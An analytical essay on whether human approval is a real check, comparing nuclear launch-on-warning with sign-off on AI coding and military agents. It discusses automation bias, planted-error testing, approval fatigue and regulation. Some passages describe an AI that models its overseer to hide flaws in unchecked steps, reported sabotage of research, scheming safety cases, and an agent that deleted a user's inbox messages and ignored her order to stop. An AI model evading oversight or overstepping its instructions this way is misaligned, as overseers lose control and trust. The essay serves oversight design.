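The claim that upstream processes settle much of the decision fits launch on warning best. Many crises last for days, which gives a president time to question the first account of events. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that officials proposed many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis early on and later dropped them. It also warns that hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30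 minutes to less than ten. More decisions might then resemble launch on warning.

The same article argues that no political leader would hand a nuclear decision to an AI or follow its advice against their own judgement, because leaders are confident in themselves. That seems right about open delegation, but even a confident president forms a judgement from a briefing, and Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped it. Advisers can help by bringing knowledge of their own, such as whether the supposed attacker has any reason to attack, but they help much less if they all rely on the same report.

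People caught all the known false alarms, but those of 1979 and 1980 are not counterexamples to (2). The American officers had working sensors that contradicted the warnings, so they do not meet its conditions. Petrov is a harder case, because he had only minutes and no sensor that could yet have contradicted the satellites, but one correct guess is little evidence of how often such guesses succeed.

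In the American cases, officers believed some machines over another. *Nuclear Launch Authority* misdescribes these cases when it concludes that human judgement overrode technical systems every time. It recommends keeping people in the loop of other high-stakes systems, with permission to override them. The record supports a narrower lesson, that a human with a second source of evidence can be a good check.

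Some evidence also suggests that people are poor judges of whether they had a second source. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without corroborating evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, then told the experimenters that there had been corroborating evidence when there was none. If this is common, an organisation cannot rely on its overseers' own accounts of whether they are checking.

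The second premise is therefore fairly well supported as a conditional claim, but the record casts doubt on how often its conditions hold. They hold much more for a president facing a surprise attack than for the duty officers who would see the warning first.

### How much do experts expect from a human in the loop?

Nearly everyone in the nuclear debate wants a human to decide whether to launch, but they disagree about how much protection this gives. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's 2024 statement on human control a valuable first step and think much work remains. They see no rush to automate, and report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis is one way AI could influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3.

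Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, is more worried. In the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), he calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". An essay in War on the Rocks adds that errors can spread undetected whether or not humans stay in the loop. It proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, although they would struggle to show that a system met that limit.

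The journalist Joshua Keating thinks the false report about the Chinese ship shows the limits of the principle. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that the bigger danger may be how people behave when they work with AI. On a Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what a human in the loop means if that person gets all their information from AI. He calls the ship case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which seems premature because, as he notes, nobody outside knows how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. If so, AI worsens an old problem with upstream framing.

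In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) also insists that humans decide, but wants AI to advise them on how an enemy would react. In his hypothetical example, American forces are about to destroy a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68% chance that China responds with large conventional attacks, a 20% chance that it does not respond, a 10% chance that it launches a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance that it launches one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

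Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do. But it is hard to test whether they do. If the true chance of a strike on Hawaii were 10% rather than 2%, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no strike in twenty such wars. Human forecasts are just as hard to test, but people may trust an exact percentage more than they should.

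Governments may not always want to keep control of nuclear launches, because giving it up could make their threats more credible. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that a leader's threat of nuclear war over a limited conflict is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, whereas a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless. In their survey experiment, British members of Parliament and members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack if Britain came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the launch.

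Answers about an imagined crisis may not predict what a real government would do. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe Perimeter as only semi-automatic, since it would have passed launch authority to a lower-level official if the leadership could not be reached. But they are right that human control has a drawback, because the power to refuse makes an accidental war less likely but also weakens a deliberate threat. Companies have no comparable reason to want AI agents that nobody can stop, although they have reasons to want fewer interruptions.

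Management professor Michael Santoro rejects the intuition that higher stakes call for a human at the last moment. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that human review can work where errors are visible, people can revisit decisions and delay is tolerable. Combat usually meets none of these conditions. His example is a war zone in which soldiers know only that a threat involves a white van. Somebody has to decide how much risk to innocent people is acceptable to avoid missing a real threat. Santoro wants commanders to decide this when they design the system, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. An analysis from the Institute for National Strategic Studies similarly counts "upstream design authority" as one form of meaningful human involvement.

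Santoro makes a strong case against relying on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system does, but the officers of 1979 knew more than their system did. Watching for patterns of failure also suits a system that makes thousands of decisions, but a single nuclear launch would offer no pattern to watch.

A weak check may still serve other purposes. Amoroso and colleagues give humans three roles in the use of weapons: catching failures, being accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision. The four-step argument concerns only the first. The other two explain why someone might want a president to decide even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues still call the arrangement a "procedural façade of control" when the person cannot catch failures.

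### Why AI agents may be easier to oversee

A programmer may approve more AI actions in a week than the number of launch decisions all presidents have faced since 1945. Approving so many is tiring, but it also allows practice and measurement. Miller (2021) argued that people and machines need chances to train together and learn from mistakes, which is difficult or impossible in nuclear early warning. Officers can rehearse, but putting a false attack into the live warning system would be reckless, as became clear in 1979 when test data accidentally entered it and caused a false alarm.

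Planting errors among an AI agent's requests, as Anthropic did, is much safer than planting false alarms in a nuclear warning system. If 100 programmers each received one planted error a month, their employer would have 1,200 results after a year, whereas nuclear historians have four well-known alarms to study. With 1,200 results, the employer could estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about three percentage points.

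People can also undo many of an agent's actions. Suppose an overseer refuses only 13.6% of wrong proposals, as the Claude Code testers did, but somebody notices and reverses 90% of the wrong actions that get through. About 9% of the wrong proposals then do lasting harm, compared with 20% for an overseer who refuses 80% of them but cannot undo anything. A careless reviewer with good backups may therefore be safer than a careful one without them, if somebody notices the damage in time.

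An AI agent's irreversible actions are the closest everyday equivalent of a launch. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives the example of sending a message to someone outside the organisation. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic found in its broader sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes eight irreversible ones. A high rate of successful approvals for other actions is little evidence that people would catch a mistake in one of these eight.

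Delay also usually does little harm when a programmer is overseeing a coding agent. The programmer normally loses an hour, while a president who delays a launch decision may lose the silo-based missiles. Most of the pressure on programmers to review quickly comes from their own organisations, so managers could remove it.

Cyber defence is an exception. An article in The Cipher Brief cites security experts who expect AI systems to find weaknesses and launch attacks faster than any human defender can respond. Waiting for a human to approve a response could then let an intruder in. Even so, a defender can often choose a reversible response, such as disconnecting a computer.

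Refusing an agent also takes less courage than defying a warning system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI could permit disobedience like Petrov's. A permission prompt offers refusal as an ordinary option, so a user who refuses disobeys nobody. The agent may also invite correction. Digital Watch reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These requests help resolve uncertainty the agent has detected, but they don't help with mistakes it has missed.

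These differences seriously weaken (3) for coding agents. The Claude Code testers had what they needed to refuse but mostly did not use it, while a president who sees only a false warning may have no basis for refusing. The outcome is similar, but the programmer's problem should be much easier to fix.

### Why AI agents may be harder to oversee

A warning radar produces the same reading whoever is watching it, but a capable AI system may have a model of its overseer, including what that person knows, checks and tends to believe. Its errors therefore need not fall at random. Suppose an overseer always checks the same nine steps of a ten-step plan. A random fault has a 90% chance of landing in a checked step, but a system that could predict which step the overseer skips could deliberately put a flaw there every time.

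The same problem would make planted errors a poor test of an overseer. An overseer might catch 90% of the faults a tester inserted and none of those an AI system chose because they were hard to see. Anthropic has already found transcripts in which models secretly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. Nuclear officers face a version of this problem, because an enemy may use decoys to fool their sensors. However, the enemy does not also write the president's briefing, whereas an AI system might write the reports its overseer relies on.

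Training an AI on human approval makes the problem worse, because it can favour reports that people believe over reports that are true. Engineers can check a radar's readings against test flights, where they know whether there was a missile, and they don't train it by rewarding alarms that officers accept.

Another difference is that an overseer may not understand what an AI agent is proposing to do in an unfamiliar branch of biology, whereas a president can understand the claim that missiles are coming, even without being able to tell whether it is true.

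*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises similar objections to comparing AI systems with human employees. The paper examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims. It objects, among other things, that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, produce more than people can realistically review, manipulate their reviewers, and make the same mistake in many places at once. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, about ten will make it, and a supervisor may soon notice. If 1,000 copies of one model share a flaw that appears on one day in a hundred, the supervisor may see nothing wrong for months and then face 1,000 errors together.

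Nuclear oversight also had time to develop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that the superpowers spent decades developing strategies and procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI more advanced than people. The nuclear comparison may therefore make the prospects for overseeing such AI look better than they are.

### Where the argument is strongest

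Long tasks combine several of these difficulties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that where checks are placed matters more as agents carry out longer sequences of actions. If a person approves a 200-step research plan and each step has an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Even a perfect reading of the plan could not have caught these errors, because they occur after the person approves it.

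Military tasks can also leave little time for review and involve actions that nobody can undo. Keating recounts that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, helped by Maven, an AI system for military command. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. A large staff would have longer per target, but would still need evidence that did not come from Maven.

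The argument therefore does not hold for all sign-off on AI agents. For today's coding agents, (4) is often true, but mainly because of habits and designs that people could change. For agents on long research or military tasks, (3) is much more plausible, and some of the conditions may be worse than in a missile warning. The table compares typical cases.

| Condition | Launch on warning | Coding agent | Agent on a long research or military task |
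|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes, set by the missile's flight | Usually as long as the user wants | Often days in research; sometimes seconds or minutes in combat |
| Frequency | Almost never | Up to dozens of requests a day | A few approvals that each cover many steps, or hundreds of targets a day |
| Reversibility | None after launch | Usually high, with backups | Mixed in research; none after a lethal strike |
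| Independent evidence | A second kind of sensor, if it reports in time | Tests, and the user's own knowledge of the project | Scarce unless somebody repeats part of the work or has a separate source |
| Competence | Enough to understand the claim, but not to verify it alone | Usually enough, if the user reads the request | May fall short of what the work requires |
| A system with aims | No, though an enemy may try to deceive the sensors | Possible | Possible, with more steps in which to hide it |

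## What would make human approval a real check?

An organisation that finds its human approval is close to nominal can improve it, drop it or leave it alone. Leaving a weak check in place can do damage if other people rely on it, even if the reviewer stops one bad proposal in ten.

### Is a weak check better than none?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court required that judges keep their own discretion and see a list of concerns about the program. Green objects that the court answered its doubts about the scores by relying on judges, who often override such scores in harmful ways. The court had little evidence that a judge's review would make inadequate scores good enough to use.

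Green also thinks human review shifts blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic system had correctly started. More than a third of the core melted, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they were working from misleading instruments that others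 had designed, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the equipment that failed first. The operators' decision to override the automatic system also shows that human intervention can do harm.

The first of two good arguments for weak oversight is that a named person remains answerable. That person has a reason to be careful, and anyone who is harmed has somebody to question. Holding the person answerable is fair only if they had the power and knowledge to prevent the harm. An organisation could meet the same need by naming the manager who chose the system and set the reviewers' workload.

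The second reply is that even a low detection rate stops some errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but that was 143 commands. If nothing else changes and false refusals do little harm, refusing those 143 commands is a benefit.

However, the designers may change something else. Suppose a company would let an agent act alone only if at most 1 action in 1,000 were harmful. It then adds human approval, assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of harmful actions, and so accepts an agent that proposes 10 in 1,000. The company expects one to get through. If the reviewers catch only 13.6%, 8.6 get through, and adding the human has made the system more than eight times as harmful. In general, if designers let the machine's error rate rise by a factor of *k*, total harm rises whenever

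*k*(1 − *d*) > 1.

A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the machine's errors can offset at most a 16% increase in those errors. To offset a doubling, the reviewer would have to catch half of all the errors.

It is unclear how often designers do this. Green's evidence comes from policies and court rulings, not error rates measured before and after an organisation added a reviewer. A weak check is probably better than none if the organisation holds the machine to the standard it would have to meet without a reviewer. Green would keep oversight, but he proposes that agencies first produce evidence that both the algorithm and the planned oversight work, and then get public approval before using them.

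### More time and separate evidence

More time helps an overseer who could find an error but has to answer too soon. The evidence that it reduces deference is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 medical experts made judgements with and without AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger (27.8 against 19.4 on the study's measure). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports the same pattern. The difference in size is weak evidence because it rests on only 38 cases, split between the two conditions. It may also have little bearing on approval, because a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong.

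Waiting usually delays a programmer by a few minutes, but a president who waits could lose the silo-based missiles. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes using AI in early warning to create more time for a decision without speeding up the decision itself. That would be an improvement as long as commanders don't use the extra minutes for more briefing. More time also helps little if the person deciding has nothing to check the report against.

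The person giving approval needs evidence from a separate source, and the historical record supports this remedy better than any other. American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking separate sensors. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems be able to work without AI. He also suggests using several models trained on different data.

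Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. If five models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in about 0.9% of cases. But if some shared flaw makes all five wrong in 5% of cases, the majority will be wrong at least that often, and adding more models with the same flaw won't help.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an AI agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. Looking directly at the database or bank account the agent changed would be an even more independent check. But somebody has to repeat part of the work, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

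### Fewer requests

Asking for approval less often is meant to preserve the overseer's attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer whose reliability is perfect up to a certain number of requests, then falls two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. A software filter scored 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones for review. A dangerous action got through if the filter allowed it or the reviewer missed it.

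| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when all went to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was therefore less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the pattern of fatigue he assumed, which he did not fit to data from real people. The simulation shows that more review can be less safe, but a company can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

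*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes companies' responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that people should be asked to approve only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval.

But fewer requests do not guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance answered fewer requests than people who reviewed every action, but the share of the assistant's excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under these rules. The rules also did not reliably save time once setup was included.

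Approving whole plans is more promising, because a plan gives people more to judge than a single command does, as well as a standard for checking later steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent can respect all its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. This is easier to notice if somebody has already agreed what the task is. Mitchell and colleagues add a review after the work, in which the agent finishes a logical unit and shows all the changes together.

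The main drawback is that people no longer see most individual actions. Software has to select the ones important enough to show them, which is another case of upstream framing. If it classifies a dangerous action as routine, nobody will have the chance to refuse it. The agent should also have to get approval again when it departs from the plan.

### Planted errors, automated checks and training

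Organisations can plant errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, a rate they would otherwise have to guess. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done safely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work to raise their scores at the expense of real oversight. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors or refuse anything slightly odd, so the organisation should also track false refusals. Small samples make individual scores imprecise. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, so planted errors are better for evaluating a team's procedure than for ranking its members.

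Automated checks can compensate for reviewers' inattention and lack of competence, at least for facts that software can verify. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. But this advantage depends on the task. In Yan's experiment, automated review stopped about 54% of the excessive actions, while people who approved each action themselves stopped roughly 60%. A command that destroys files may look dangerous in any project, but whether somebody wants a $25 lounge pass depends on that person. People may also review less carefully when they expect software to catch the errors.

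Training and rotation are supposed to maintain skill and alertness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts, regular work without AI and moving people between tasks. These are sensible ideas from older research on automation, but little direct evidence shows how much they improve oversight of AI agents. Green found that automation bias persists after training. The best evidence for training comes from the Petrov-style experiment, in which volunteers who had seen the AI fail were much less likely to follow its advice to launch, though they may simply have stopped trusting it.

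Keeping people in practice need not reduce output much. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working without it on one day in ten reduces total output by 5%. Changing incentives may be harder. Mitchell and colleagues say that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and that organisations should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

### Making approval matter less

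An organisation can also limit what an agent can do, so that a careless approval does less harm. These limits don't depend on the overseer's judgement, so they still work when the overseer is tired, biased or underqualified. For example, deleted files can stay recoverable for a month, and payments above a certain amount can wait a day before they leave the account.

The limit has to be in software that the agent cannot override. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but nothing enforced the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

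*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the ones that can't. This should help, although nobody has shown how much. Making actions reversible requires storage, adds delay and makes agents less useful, and some work can't avoid irreversible steps, such as sending an offer to a supplier. For those steps, a company might combine a separate source of evidence, an automated check and a person who has time to read.

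Commanders cannot recall a missile after launch, which is an argument for responding to a doubtful warning only with steps they can reverse. Nuclear forces already do this to some extent, as when SAC started its bombers' engines in 1980.

### Nuclear proposals that go beyond a human in the loop

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states broadly agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, but found no clear definition of which actions that covers. The paper calls for safety standards and reliability testing to support the principle. Other researchers have made more specific proposals, most of which could also apply to AI agents.

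*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year. The proposal follows the regulation of civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark for a large release of radioactive material of less than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation. This type of rule sets the required result and lets engineers decide how to achieve it, whereas a promise to keep a human in the loop prescribes a feature without setting a required level of safety.

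To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system produces false threat data once in 100 years. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, operators then miss it 1 time in 10, and the president then orders a launch 1 time in 10. The annual risk is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in a million,

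which is ten times the proposed ceiling. The operators' miss rate in this calculation has to be the rate for data that has already got past the other systems. If such data is unusually convincing and they miss half of it, the risk is five times higher again.

The method is valuable because it treats the human as one safeguard with a failure rate. But that rate is among the hardest to estimate, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method struggles with human and organisational factors. Observation can't settle the matter either, because it would take about 30 million years without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10 million per year. Saltini and Pan reply that if states find the risk impossible to quantify, the attempt will at least have shown how little the promise of human control guarantees.

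A numerical ceiling would be much easier to test for AI agents. If a company allowed one seriously harmful action in 100,000, 300,000 actions without a seriously harmful one would give it 95% confidence that the agents met the limit. A hundred agents that each took 1,000 actions a day would reach that number in three days. The test works only for harm that somebody notices, and if future work resembles past work. It would provide little reassurance about an agent that behaved well until it had an unusual opportunity.

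The second proposal is for fail-safe reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In it, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. GAO's 1981 investigation of NORAD was a partial precedent, although it came after the false alarms it examined.

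For AI agents, outside reviewers could examine permissions, logs, incidents and measured detection rates together. They would have to repeat the review whenever the model changed substantially, because a new version might make different errors. Companies would have to pay for this and give outsiders access to sensitive systems. The review could also become a formality, just as an approval can.

Finally, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard risk assessment to evaluate AI in NC3. It would test AI systems together with their operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It would also simulate attacks to see how they respond. A company using an AI agent could similarly test its staff with the agent at the end of a long shift before relying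 on their approval. This is close to Green's demand for evidence before adoption.

### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

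Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that making people aware of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and incentives may cause it. Article 26 does require that organisation to assign competent people to oversight. The awareness duty would be difficult to enforce, since for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. Such standards could go further and require measured detection and false-refusal rates.

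As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed by use in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

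Even after those dates, the article will not cover nuclear command systems, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (quoted in Verfassungsblog). Many ordinary coding agents will probably also fall outside the article, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for.

### Who checks the automated checker?

If software reviews actions because people can't review them all, somebody has to know whether that software works. A second automated checker could review the first, but it would need checking too. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would watch for signs that a human overseer was losing attention, but these would be another system to trust.

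This regress can stop in a few ways. Some checkers are simple enough for experts to inspect completely, such as the small program that verifies a formal proof. Others can test a claim directly, for example by restoring a backup. When the checker is itself an AI model, people can measure its error rate instead of reviewing individual actions. They can do this slowly, with expert help, during working hours and with no agent waiting on them.

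Random inspection is a poor way to test a checker when errors are rare. If one in 1,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous, a random sample of 100 allowed actions has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Planting 100 dangerous actions is more informative. If the checker misses 11 of them, its miss rate is probably between 6% and 19%. But people have to invent those test actions, and the checker may do worse on dangers that nobody thought of. Scalable oversight methods may help people find such cases, but someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

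People also have to decide what the checker should refuse. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers could disagree in the same way, because "too risky" depends partly on how much risk someone is willing to accept. A more accurate checker cannot settle that disagreement. Whoever sets its threshold decides how many dangerous actions to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions, and that decision may affect far more actions than any single approval.
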